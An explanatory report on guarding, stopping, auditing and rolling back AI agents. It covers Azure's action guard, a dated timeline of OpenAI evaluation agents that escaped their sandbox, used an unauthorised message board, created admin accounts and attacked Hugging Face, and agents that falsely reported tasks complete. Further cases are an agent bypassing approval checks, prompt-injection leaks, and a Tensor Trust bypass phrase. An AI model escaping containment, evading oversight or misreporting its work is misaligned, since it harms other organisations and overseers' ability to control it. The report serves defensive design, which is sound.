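### Judging the operation, the target and the evidence

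Microsoft now lets the Azure agent in production read freely, requires a person's approval for any change, and does not let it delete. This is safe, but it treats every change alike. Microsoft notes that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time".

It is therefore building a separate guard, outside the agent's reasoning, that considers three things together before an action runs:

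- **The operation.** Restarting a machine is usually less serious than shutting it down.
- **The target.** A disposable test machine matters less than one that other services depend on.
- **The evidence.** Current, corroborated checks count for more than missing ones or a memory of a similar case.

Low-risk actions with current evidence would go ahead. Actions that affect a critical target or lack enough evidence would wait for a person. For example, an agent could shut down a test machine unattended if all five checks were current, but not if two were missing. A shutdown of a critical machine would wait for a person in either case.

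This would have stopped the original shutdown if the request had reached the guard. The agent's earlier shutdown bypassed the approval policy, so a better policy on the same path would not have stopped it.

The guard should read the result and time of each check directly from the system that ran it and ignore the agent's own report, as a gate on a tool call should.

Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of its design and gives no error rates for it. A model that does the scoring will sometimes be wrong, and a persuasive but false log entry could mislead it. Microsoft's last review question for such systems is still a useful test of any design: does the action reliably stop being automatic when evidence is missing, old or ambiguous?

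### When the boundary itself fails

If an agent gets past the limits of its environment, refusing its next action may not be enough, because it may have found a way around the checks. A person or a program has to stop the whole run. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, this took a long time despite several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or response |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
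| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage. OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the affected service and resumes its evaluations |
| 11–12 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
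| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and blocks the evaluation from running |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down its remaining work with that family of models |

Most of these dates come from two OpenAI documents, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The June alert also comes from the technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) independently dates the start of the attack to 11 July and says it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th. But METR investigated the agents' behavior, so the account of OpenAI's response comes mainly from OpenAI.

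OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* says that Hugging Face's security team and its own agents detected and stopped the activity on their systems, while METR attributes the end of the attack to the runs finishing. Both may be right. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation came a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI acted quickly after that alert. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Most of the delay came earlier, between the first warnings and the decision to stop. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack and reached people who could have acted on it.

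*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) criticises OpenAI for doing nothing about the activity in late May and acting only when the agents' traffic caused an outage. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner, but says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The team that had the warning wasn't the one making the decision. Skyvern had a similar problem when its policy check refused a click and the rest of the program never read the refusal.

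The case for pausing on 27 June didn't depend on predicting the attack, because delaying an internal evaluation by a day does little harm compared with a break-in at another company. Still, the decision looks worse now than it would have at the time, since staff could not know that an attack would follow. A rule that stopped work after every alert would also interrupt a lot of harmless work.

### From alarm to stop

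When a severe alert reaches OpenAI's staff, they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, the evaluation continued despite the uncertainty. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the most serious cases without waiting for anyone. It also seems readier to stop work now. In September, according to Green, it paused further training of its latest internal model after catching an agent contacting an outside chatbot.

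Thirty minutes can still be a long time for an agent. The damage before a stop is roughly:

actions per minute × (minutes to raise the alarm + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

If the clean-up agent wrongly deletes 30 files a minute, the company loses 1,080 files when the alarm takes 5 minutes, a person takes 30 to decide and the stop takes 1. An automatic stop removes the 30-minute decision and reduces the loss to 180. Limiting the agent to five deletions a minute also reduces the loss to 180, even with the 30-minute decision. The limit makes the agent's ordinary work take six times as long, but it doesn't depend on software judging correctly when to stop.

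All of this assumes that something raises the alarm. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim comes from testing the system on the same incident, after investigators had used what they learned from it to improve the monitoring. Someone would also have had to act on the alert.

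A monitor that isn't running sends no alerts, just like one that has found nothing wrong, so the company needs a way to tell the two apart. One way is to give the clean-up agent a key to the drive that expires after ten minutes, and have the monitor renew it while everything looks normal. If the monitor crashes, the key expires and the agent loses access. This makes the monitor fail closed, but a faulty monitor can also stop a clean-up that is working properly.

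Monitoring is useful even when every check before an action has passed, because conditions can change during the action. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulation of robots in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. When conditions changed during an action, every unsafe action continued without their system, but only 22.2% continued when monitoring could interrupt the robot. Since some unsafe actions still continued, a stop mechanism can't replace limits on what the robot is able to do.

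To stop an agent, the company also has to end its current process, stop its sub-agents, cancel scheduled runs and prevent anyone from restarting the job out of habit. A list of everything that uses the same model and credentials would speed this up. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the models involved. It then found another copy still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

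The company must revoke the agent's credentials too, since anyone who has a copy can keep using them after the agent stops. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Revoking credentials is easier if the agent has its own. Anthropic gives each Claude Cowork session a limited token that it can revoke without affecting the user's. If the clean-up agent shared the manager's password, revoking it would lock the manager out as well, so someone might hesitate to do it.

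The company should also name the people who are allowed to stop the agent, make sure one of them is always on call, and require a different person to approve the restart. It should practise stopping the agent on an ordinary working day, partly because a stop can come at a bad moment, such as after the agent has deleted a file but before it has told the owner.

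## How can wrong or half-finished work be undone?

Suppose the manager finds that the clean-up agent is using the wrong date to decide which files are old, and stops it partway through. The archive still has the deleted files, so the company can restore them, but it can't take back the emails the agent sent to their owners. How much the company can recover depends on which actions the agent took and in what order.

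### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes by what it takes to reverse them. The clean-up agent's possible actions cover all four:

| Class | In the clean-up | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the world | Listing files, reading them, looking up owners | Nothing |
| Exactly reversible | Copying a file to the archive, or deleting an original that has a good copy | Removing the copy, or putting the file back with the same contents, location and permissions |
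| Offset by compensation | Emailing an owner | Sending a correction, though the owner has still read the first email |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a file | Nothing works |

How reversible an action is depends on the situation as well as the tool. A deleted file can be restored only if a good copy exists, so the agent should make and check a copy before it deletes the original.

The order in which the agent works across files also affects how much must be undone. Suppose it copies a file, deletes the original and emails the owner before starting the next file. If the manager stops it after 200 of 412 files, the company has 200 files to restore and up to 200 corrections to send. If the agent instead makes all the copies before it deletes anything, the company has nothing to restore or correct after a stop at 200 copies. But a later stop, after the deletions and before the emails,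 could leave hundreds of owners uninformed.

The company can also postpone the irreversible step. The agent could move files to a holding folder, and a separate program could erase them after 30 days. Zhai and colleagues recommend this kind of change because a better model can't reduce the harm from an action that has already happened.

They also propose a rule for requests that change midway. The agent finds its earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, and keeps all the work before that point. In tests with simulated tools, the results were about as good as starting again, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. But the rule assumes that exactly reversible actions never conflict with the new request. If the manager says halfway through to keep all the Lisbon files, the agent would go back to just before its first email to a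 Lisbon owner. That owner's file would stay deleted, because the agent deleted it before that point.

### Snapshots and checkpoints

A snapshot is a saved copy of files at one moment. A checkpoint also saves the agent's own state, such as its context and its place in the task, so a run can resume from that point. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes saving the affected state just before each destructive action.

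A snapshot helps only if it covers everything the agent changed. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to undo a failed step in 15 trials. Two standard Git commands left a median of 73 differences behind, mostly because Git restores only the files it tracks. No run could then continue correctly. When the researchers also removed the untracked files, 12 of the 15 runs passed. The other three involved changed file permissions, which Git had not restored. The researchers' own system passed all 15 trials, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds.

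Restoring a local snapshot does not undo effects outside the machine. If the company restores the clean-up agent to Monday's checkpoint, the emails it sent on Tuesday stay in the owners' inboxes. The agent also loses its record of having sent them, so it may send them again.

### The email that may or may not have gone

An agent can be unsure what it has done even without a restore. Suppose it asks the mail service to tell Ana that her file is in the archive, and the request times out. The service may never have received the request, it may have sent the email but its reply was lost, or it may still be processing the request. The agent gets the same timeout in all three cases. If it gives up, Ana may never hear about her file, and if it retries, she may get two emails.

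Checking whether an action succeeded before retrying it prevents only some duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on six simulated services, including a mail service whose Sent folder takes two minutes to show new messages. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models, instructed to do everything exactly once, repeated it in only 0.5% of runs because they checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they checked, found nothing and tried again, which caused duplicates in 56% of runs. In another test, where the network silently delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs. Across the study, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

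Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose that whenever the original request has failed, the agent gets the email sent within time T, which requires resending within T. Now suppose the original request is still in progress and will take longer than T plus the Sent folder's delay. Everything the agent can observe before resending is the same as if the request had failed, so it resends, and Ana gets both emails.

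If the longest possible delay is known, the agent can wait that long plus the folder's delay and then check. This worked in 99% of runs when every late request took 90 seconds and the agent allowed two minutes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours and the agent allowed one hour, 16% of runs still had duplicates, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

A request key avoids the wait:

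1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a unique key for this particular email and saves it.
2. It sends the key with the request.
3. The mail service records the key along with the result.
4. If the harness retries, it sends the same key. The service recognises it and returns the original result without sending a second email.

When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, agents used them in 98% of the runs with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried late requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry. The harness should manage the keys, because the model may not reuse them.

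A key works only if the service recognises it. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) attached keys to every request that changed something, but only three of the 12 services in their main test recognised them. On those three, agents recovered every time with no duplicates. Across all 12, keys reduced the share of trials with duplicates only from 53% to 45%. The agents used two small models, but a stronger model could not change whether a service recognises keys.

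If the company's mail service ignores keys, the agent's response should depend on which mistake is worse. A second notice would only annoy Ana, but a missing one could leave her searching for her file, so the agent should wait, check the Sent folder, and resend the notice if it isn't there. For a payment, the agent should ask a person. In Li's tests, the strongest models caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to check (13%) than when they did (28% to 31%), because they usually asked the human operator when they couldn't check.

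### Holding effects back until the end

Another approach is to prevent actions from taking effect until software has checked the whole task. Cordon does this by treating a task as a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. For a clean-up of files on a local machine, it would work roughly as follows:

1. **Intercept.** Cordon receives each tool call before it runs and attaches it to the current transaction.
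2. **Change a shadow copy.** The agent's deletions apply to a separate view of the files. The agent works with that view, while everyone else still has the originals.
3. **Hold outward effects.** Emails go into an outbox. Each entry records the recipient, the message, the earlier results that went into it, any approval it needs and a request key.
4. **Validate the whole flow.** Cordon checks the file changes and emails together. It could find, for example, that an email contains a summary of a payroll file, even if no line in it matches the original.
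5. **Commit or discard.** If the checks pass, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the emails. Otherwise, it discards both.

Cordon saves a list of planned changes before it commits, so it can finish or reverse the file changes if the machine crashes halfway. It resends an email that may already have been sent only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which the agent's actions would break a policy. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 beforehand and detected another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted many files. A sandbox would have allowed this, but Cordon counted the pending deletions, found they exceeded a limit and discarded them.

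The researchers designed the tasks around the risks that Cordon is meant to catch, so its perfect score may not carry over to other tasks. The cost is also hard to judge from these tests:

| How the test handled risky actions | Average task time, including approval | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.6 seconds | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, all approved | 31.4 seconds | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, all rejected | 23.6 seconds | 1.42 million |

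Some of the savings came from stopping harmful runs early, which would not happen in an ordinary clean-up. Cordon's own processing took 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding waits for approval. Cordon did not appear to make agents worse at harmless tasks. They completed 90% of one set with it and 87.5% without it, and all of another set either way.

Cordon can hold back only the actions it can intercept. An agent also sometimes needs the real result of one action before it can take the next. The clean-up agent needs a receipt from the archive before it deletes a file, but an upload waiting in an outbox produces no receipt. The company would have to split the job into two transactions, one for the uploads and one for the deletions and emails. If the files are in a cloud service, the deletions are outward effects too, and Cordon cannot roll them back once it has released them.

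### Compensation

Databases had a similar problem with long transactions, which could block other users from the same records for hours. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long transaction into short ones that take effect immediately. Each short transaction T has a compensating transaction C that offsets it. If the first three succeed and the fourth fails, the system runs:

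T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

In the clean-up, T₁ copies a file to the archive, T₂ deletes the original and T₃ emails the owner. To offset these steps, C₃ sends a correction, C₂ puts the file back and C₁ removes the archive copy. They run in reverse order because removing the archive copy first would destroy the only copy left. For the same reason, C₁ must not run if C₂ fails.

A compensating action, such as a refund, doesn't erase the original error. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. Compensating actions can also time out, so they need their own request keys.

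*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to undo an agent's actions. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the task, and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS records each action on a stack, and a separate "undo agent" reverses them if a measure of severity indicates that the repair has gone wrong. SagaLLM relies on the model to write a correct reversal for every step. If a task has only a few kinds of action, people could write and test the reversals in advance instead.

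### Errors that a restore can cause

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can repeat its external actions, even when the service uses reference numbers to detect duplicate requests. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob under a newly generated reference number. The agent then calls a service that Bob controls, which returns a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent repeats the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

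In one experiment, all ten restored runs made a duplicate payment, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. Turning off the model's randomness would not reliably prevent this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output. None of the 12 agent frameworks examined in the same study guarantees that a tool call takes effect only once.

A restore can also revive permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use approval code and deletes the data. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after it received the code and tells it to delete another customer's data. The restored agent still has the code but no record of using it. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the service checked only that the code was genuine, but failed when the service kept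 its own list of used codes.

To prevent both problems, Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions, kept by software between the agent and its tools. When a restored agent makes a call, a language model compares it with the log:

- If the call has the same purpose as a logged one, the agent receives the saved reply and the action does not run again.
- If it differs in something important, such as the recipient, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
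- If it uses a spent approval, the software warns the agent before the call runs.

The log must survive the restore, so it can't be part of the checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested the system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be misled by an attack. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports that a system called Crab also returns saved replies so that a restored agent does not repeat completed actions. The clean-up company could avoid relying on a model by having the harness save each email's request key outside the checkpoint, under the file's identity and the email's purpose. A restored agent that tried to notify Ana about the same file would then get the same key.

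### Errors that a restore cannot fix

Even a perfect restore does not remove the cause of an error if the cause predates the checkpoint or is part of the task itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems. They judged that restoring the agents' state to just before the origin would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared state that a local restore does not reach.

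If the clean-up agent planned to sort files by creation date instead of last-opened date, restoring its state from just before the first deletion would restore the same plan. Someone would have to correct the plan before the agent resumed.

Someone also has to notice the error and work out when it began. Half the errors began within the first 18% of the run, usually long before the failure was visible. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and no response fully removed the error. Some agents that were stuck in a loop changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in a different form.

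A language model identified these origins, and no person has systematically checked its work. Its choice was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the 88 runs that had one, although the model and the human labelers were answering slightly different questions. In almost all runs, the agents changed nothing outside their own systems, so the study cannot show how well agents recover after sending an email or making a payment.

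*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and calls rollback "the rarest capability". These works focus more on how agents store and retrieve information than on how to correct it. A company that asks its agent to forget a false rule about Lisbon files may therefore also need to find the summaries and decisions the rule has already influenced.

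### Does the ability to undo justify less approval?

If the company can restore any deleted file for 30 days, approving each deletion may seem unnecessary. The manager could instead check the whole batch afterwards, which takes less time and allows a comparison with the actual result.

This depends on someone noticing a mistake before the 30 days are over. Let q be the chance of that, R the cost of restoring a file and H the harm if it is gone for good. The expected cost of a wrong deletion is:

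q × R + (1 − q) × H

If restoring a file costs $50, losing it costs $20,000 and the chance of noticing a wrong deletion in time is 90%, each wrong deletion costs $2,045 on average. Raising the chance to 99% reduces this to about $250. A verifier that checks every batch may therefore be worth more than a longer holding period if nobody checks the files during it. The company also has to test that restoring works, and the agent must not be able to empty the holding folder.

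Blocking every action that lacks a good way to reverse it does not work well either. POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse a proposed action, scores each step from 0 to 1, and blocks the action if the lowest score is below 0.8. Kang and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of simulated customer service, and POLAR improved the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations. It helped four of the six models with airline tasks, but it often lowered the scores of stronger models. One model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. This may be because customers sometimes want things that can't be reversed, and blocking those actions stops the agent from doing its job.

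Kang and colleagues caution that their score measures whether people could recover from an action, not whether it is safe or whether the user authorised it. The difference matters most when an agent discloses information. Reading the payroll file belongs to the class of actions that change nothing, which looks harmless, but it puts the salaries in the agent's context. If the agent then emails them to an outsider, restoring the file won't help, because the file hasn't changed. The company can delete its own copy of the email and ask the recipient to do the same, but it can't make the recipient forget the salaries.

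Some effects remain after an action is reversed. Restarting a machine does not recover the sales a shop lost during the outage, and restoring a file does not help an owner who needed it for a meeting yesterday.

The company could let the clean-up agent copy files and move them to the holding folder without approval, as long as a verifier checks each batch well before the 30 days end. A person should approve the final erasure. Neither a snapshot nor a correction can undo a leak, so the agent should have access only to the files it needs to read, and its email tool should send only the fixed notice to a file's owner.

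## How can an outsider tell whether an environment meets these criteria?

The manager can check the clean-up agent's permissions and try restoring a file from the holding folder. But suppose a client has confidential contracts on the same drive and wants to know whether the agent could leak or delete them. The client can't inspect the company's systems freely, so it has to rely on evidence from other people.

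| Evidence | What it can establish | What the client still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | How the vendor or company describes the design | That the description is accurate and that this installation matches it |
| Scores | Which protections a product has, on a common scale | That the scorer checked them and that the company configured them the same way |
| Tests | How the environment responded to particular attempts | That the company still runs the same system and that untested routes are safe too |
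| Records of operation | What happened at the points where something kept a record | That the records are complete and nobody has changed them |
| Proof | That a property follows from certain assumptions, or that a particular program produced an output | That the assumptions hold |

### What documentation leaves out

Anthropic's documentation rates the isolation of both gVisor and virtual machines as "Excellent (with correct setup)". A client can learn from this rating what the technology can do, but not whether the company set it up correctly. Default settings also matter, as with the Azure agent's open network mode.

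Some evaluations also rely on a vendor's description. LatticeFlow AI publishes an evaluation of the sandbox in Anthropic's managed agents that reads the environment's configuration. If the sandbox runs in Anthropic's cloud, the evaluation gives it full marks because it assumes the platform enforces the boundary as described. If the customer hosts the sandbox, the evaluation reports an error, because only a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) could verify the isolation.

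### Scoring a sandbox

In March 2026, a developer known as georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposed scoring sandboxes on seven layers of protection. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4:

- **0:** There is no protection.
- **1:** The protection works only if the program inside cooperates.
- **2:** Software enforces the protection, and the program inside can't bypass it, but an operator could change it.
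- **3:** The operating system's kernel enforces it, and nothing can undo it once it applies.
- **4:** Whatever needs protecting doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely someone can adjust each protection. The table gives strengths for an invented environment with a strong virtual machine, an open network and raw credentials:

| Layer | Invented environment | Strength |
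|---|---|---|
| 1. Separation from the host | Its own virtual machine | 4 |
| 2. Resource limits | Fixed memory and processor share | 4 |
| 3. Files | None of the host's files are inside | 4 |
| 4. Network | Code can reach any address | 0 |
| 5. Credentials | The agent can read a storage key | 1 |
| 6. Control of actions | Nothing checks tool calls | 0 |
| 7. Records | The agent can edit the log | 1 |

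The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials each have a strength of at least 2. In this environment their strengths are 4, 0 and 1, so it fails. A script could read the storage key, use it to download the client's contracts and send them anywhere. The environment would have passed a rule based on averages, because the average over all seven layers is exactly 2. georgebuilds says this setup is the most common and calls it "a false sense of security".

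An environment that passes the rule can still allow theft, because strength measures how hard a protection is to bypass, not whether it blocks the right things. Claude Cowork would probably have scored at least 2 on all three layers when an attacker's instructions made it upload a user's files through an approved address. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software company, estimates that the network boundary in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident also had a strength of 2.

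No product covers all seven layers well, so georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the highest score at each layer. This works if every route to the protected thing passes through the stronger control. But suppose the company adds a credential proxy with a strength of 3 to the invented environment and forgets to remove the old storage key. The highest-score rule raises the credentials layer from 1 to 3, even though the agent can still read the key. A better rule would be:

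strength of a layer = lowest, over all routes, of the strongest control on that route

The route through the proxy has a strength of 3 and the route through the old key has a strength of 1, so the layer stays at 1 until someone removes the key.

The published scores also need checking. TechRadar reports that nearly all of the scores, which cover 26 products, are inferences from documentation rather than test results. The project identifies the unverified scores and supplies a program for testing the claims on a real sandbox. The scores also leave out what happens after containment fails, such as whether anyone can stop the agent and how quickly a warning reaches a person.

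### Turning review questions into tests

Microsoft ends its account of the Azure agent with five questions for reviewing such systems, and says that a "no" to any of them means the agent isn't properly guarded. That can't be right for the first two, where "no" is the safe answer, and the third asks for a list. The questions are more useful as tests with a clear pass condition:

| What Microsoft asks | Test on the clean-up agent | Pass condition |
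|---|---|---|
| Can the agent inspect, change or bypass the machinery that controls it? | From inside the sandbox, try to read and change the harness, its rules and its credentials | Every attempt fails |
| Can it reach the same effect another way? | Try to destroy a protected test file with the delete tool, a command, a script and an overwrite | The file is intact after each attempt |
| How can sensitive data get in or out? | Plant a fake password in a document and try to send it to an unlisted address and to a stranger's account at the archive provider | The password never reaches the model's context, and neither destination receives it |
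| Can the platform trace every important action? | Ask someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct ten deletions from the records | They can explain all ten without asking the agent |
| Do actions stop being automatic when evidence is missing, old or unclear? | Switch off the policy service, then make it return an old answer | Nothing is deleted, and a person receives an alert |

The second test matters even when the owner has carefully redesigned the system. Microsoft recently found that its agent could carry out a blocked action through another channel that bypassed the checks, and has since fixed the flaw.

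Each test also needs a control run. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) points out that an agent can appear safe in a data-leak test simply because it failed its task. If the clean-up agent deletes nothing while the policy service is off, the tester should switch the service back on and confirm that the agent can delete a permitted file, to rule out a broken delete tool as the cause.

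The tester should also run the forbidden commands directly, without the model, because a model's refusal to run them doesn't show that the sandbox would block them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government agencies, warns that models may behave differently during evaluation.

The number of attempts matters most when a model decides which actions to block. If the model blocks 100 out of 100 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. A fixed rule in code normally gives the same answer to the same request, so repeating the request is less useful and the tester should try as many different routes as possible.

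### Keeping records the agent cannot change

Tests show what an environment can do, and records show what happened while people were using it. Microsoft wants the platform to identify six things for every important action. For a deletion by the clean-up agent, they would be:

1. who asked for the clean-up
2. what the agent did
3. which file it affected
4. what data the request carried
5. what evidence supported the deletion, such as the result of the legal-hold check
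6. whose authority the agent was using

Under Microsoft's rule, the environment may narrow a user's authority, but the agent must never widen it. If a trainee who isn't allowed to delete files asks a clean-up agent to delete one, the record should show a refusal.

The agent must not be able to write or erase these records. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The guidance therefore recommends giving agents no write access to logs.

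For the clean-up agent, the gate, the outgoing proxy and the storage service should each send records to a separate system. That system can make changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before it:

new hash = hash(new entry + previous hash)

If someone alters an old entry, its hash and all the later ones change. The client can detect this if it has kept a copy of a recent hash, but otherwise the company could recalculate the whole chain. The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. To look for missing entries, an auditor could compare the company's records with the archive provider's list of uploads.

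Anthropic notes that after a poisoned tool result has led an agent to leak data, an accurate log may show only a successful, authorised request. Investigators also need the text the model had read. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that full logs of agents' work are often long, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to find what matters.

Strong isolation also makes an environment harder to monitor. Anthropic found with Claude Cowork that a virtual machine shuts out a company's attack-detection software, which leaves only logs to read afterwards. The highest-score rule wouldn't account for this problem either, because even a good monitor can't detect what happens inside a strong virtual machine.

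Putting a monitor inside the virtual machine might restore some visibility, but an agent that took control of the machine could disable the monitor. Monitoring traffic at the boundary is safer. The proxy could raise an alert as soon as the clean-up agent tried to reach an unlisted address, though it wouldn't detect the agent damaging files inside the machine.

### What a proof can guarantee

A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including those that nobody has tried in a test. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) provides such proofs for agents facing prompt injection and checks them with Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies each step of a proof.

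The proofs compare the agent with a hypothetical reference agent. Both follow the same plan, which is fixed before they read anything an outsider could have written, and both run under the same monitor. The reference agent treats outsiders' text as data and never follows instructions in it, but the real agent may follow them and make a tool call the attacker chose, possibly one that contains the agent's secrets.

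The monitor keeps a set C of tools that the agent may use at that moment. It allows a call only if the tool is in C and the details of the call meet any conditions on that tool. A fence is a rule that removes a set of tools R from C as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. If I is the set of tools that an injected instruction could call, the theorem requires two things:

- I ⊆ R, so the fence removes every tool that an injection could call.
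- No trusted input puts any tool in R back into C.

If both hold, the agent has what Dongol calls relative integrity, which means an attacker can't make it do anything that the reference couldn't also do after reading some outsider's text. It also has relative robustness, which adds that the attacker can learn only what the reference could also reveal while taking the same actions. The result holds for every plan of this kind, however the attacker words the instruction and whenever the model obeys it.

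The proof works because the agent has no injected instruction to obey before it reads untrusted text, and the monitor refuses every injected call afterwards. The fence must therefore be in place before the agent reads that text. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then sets the fence, so an instruction in the email can send the secret out before the fence is set. Setting the fence after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret doesn't help, because the instruction can still send out whatever was already in the agent's memory before the fence is set.

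Removing a tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text can also stop legitimate work. Even a list of filenames is untrusted text if outsiders can name files, so the clean-up agent would lose its delete tool when it listed the first folder. One solution is to start a new session with an empty context before restoring the tool. Ordinary code would have to carry the list of files across, because the model could obey an instruction hidden in the names if it read them again.

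Narrower limits block less work but protect against less. In a test based on a banking agent, a list of approved payees stopped payments to strangers, but a prompt injection could still make the agent pay an approved payee twice.

The guarantee also depends on the reference. If the clean-up plan sends each notice to the owner's address written in the document, an outsider who replaces that address with their own will receive the notice. The reference would send it there too, so this isn't an attack under the proof's definition. The proof also assumes that the plan and monitor work correctly, and it doesn't cover delays, refusals to work or leaks through indirect signals such as timing. The company would still have to show that its software matches the model in the proof.

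An outsider can miss an attack by checking the wrong property. Dongol replayed recorded answers from Tensor Trust, a game in which players tell a model to grant access only to someone with a secret code. In 43 accounts, the model also accepted the words "correct password" in square brackets. Dongol imagined a private record behind each account. Relative integrity held, and so did a separate property about leaks, because someone who supplied the right code would have received the same record. Only relative robustness failed, because under that property no single input should open all 43 accounts. The accounts were selected because this input worked on them, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

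The same paper covers programs that run partly inside an enclave, a hardware-protected area that shields code from the rest of the machine. In one example, an outside program suggests where the enclave will find an entry in its own table. An attacker can change the result of the lookup unless the enclave checks the suggestion against the table. The proofs cover the programs' C code, but not the compiler or the hardware.

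### Proving what the agent ran

A proof about a safe design doesn't help the client if the company runs something else. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, assume that whoever hosts an agent might secretly replace its model, change its inputs or invent its answers. Their system, VET, lets an outsider check an output in three steps:

1. The host publishes an identity document that lists the agent's model and tools and explains how to verify each one. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document, so a change to the document changes the identifier.
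2. The host collects a proof for each exchange with the model or a tool.
3. The outsider checks the proofs and confirms that they form one consistent run containing the output.

Grigor and colleagues favour web proofs for a model that another company provides over the internet. A notary takes part in the encrypted connection without being able to read it, then signs a commitment to the exchange. The host can later reveal selected parts of the exchange while keeping its passwords hidden. A call with a proof usually takes less than three times as long as one without.

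A proxy inside an enclave adds almost no delay, but it handles the unencrypted text, so privacy depends on the hardware. A purely cryptographic proof of the computation would not rely on special hardware, but it takes roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself, which is impractical for a large model.

VET could show the client that the declared model proposed deleting a contract, but not that the deletion was right, because the proof would be just as valid if the model had misread a date or obeyed a hidden instruction. The host can also withhold results, so a company could run the agent ten times and publish only the best run. VET also assumes that the notary is honest and that the model provider and other outside services behave as specified.

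### What official guidance asks for

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain covers many of the same protections but emphasizes identity more. Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys, and systems should refuse any agent that isn't on a trusted register. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and software should check permission for each action, not just at start-up.

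The agencies also recommend that agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. They want companies to test their response to a compromised agent, arrange regular outside reviews of systems with powerful access, and give agents more freedom only gradually.

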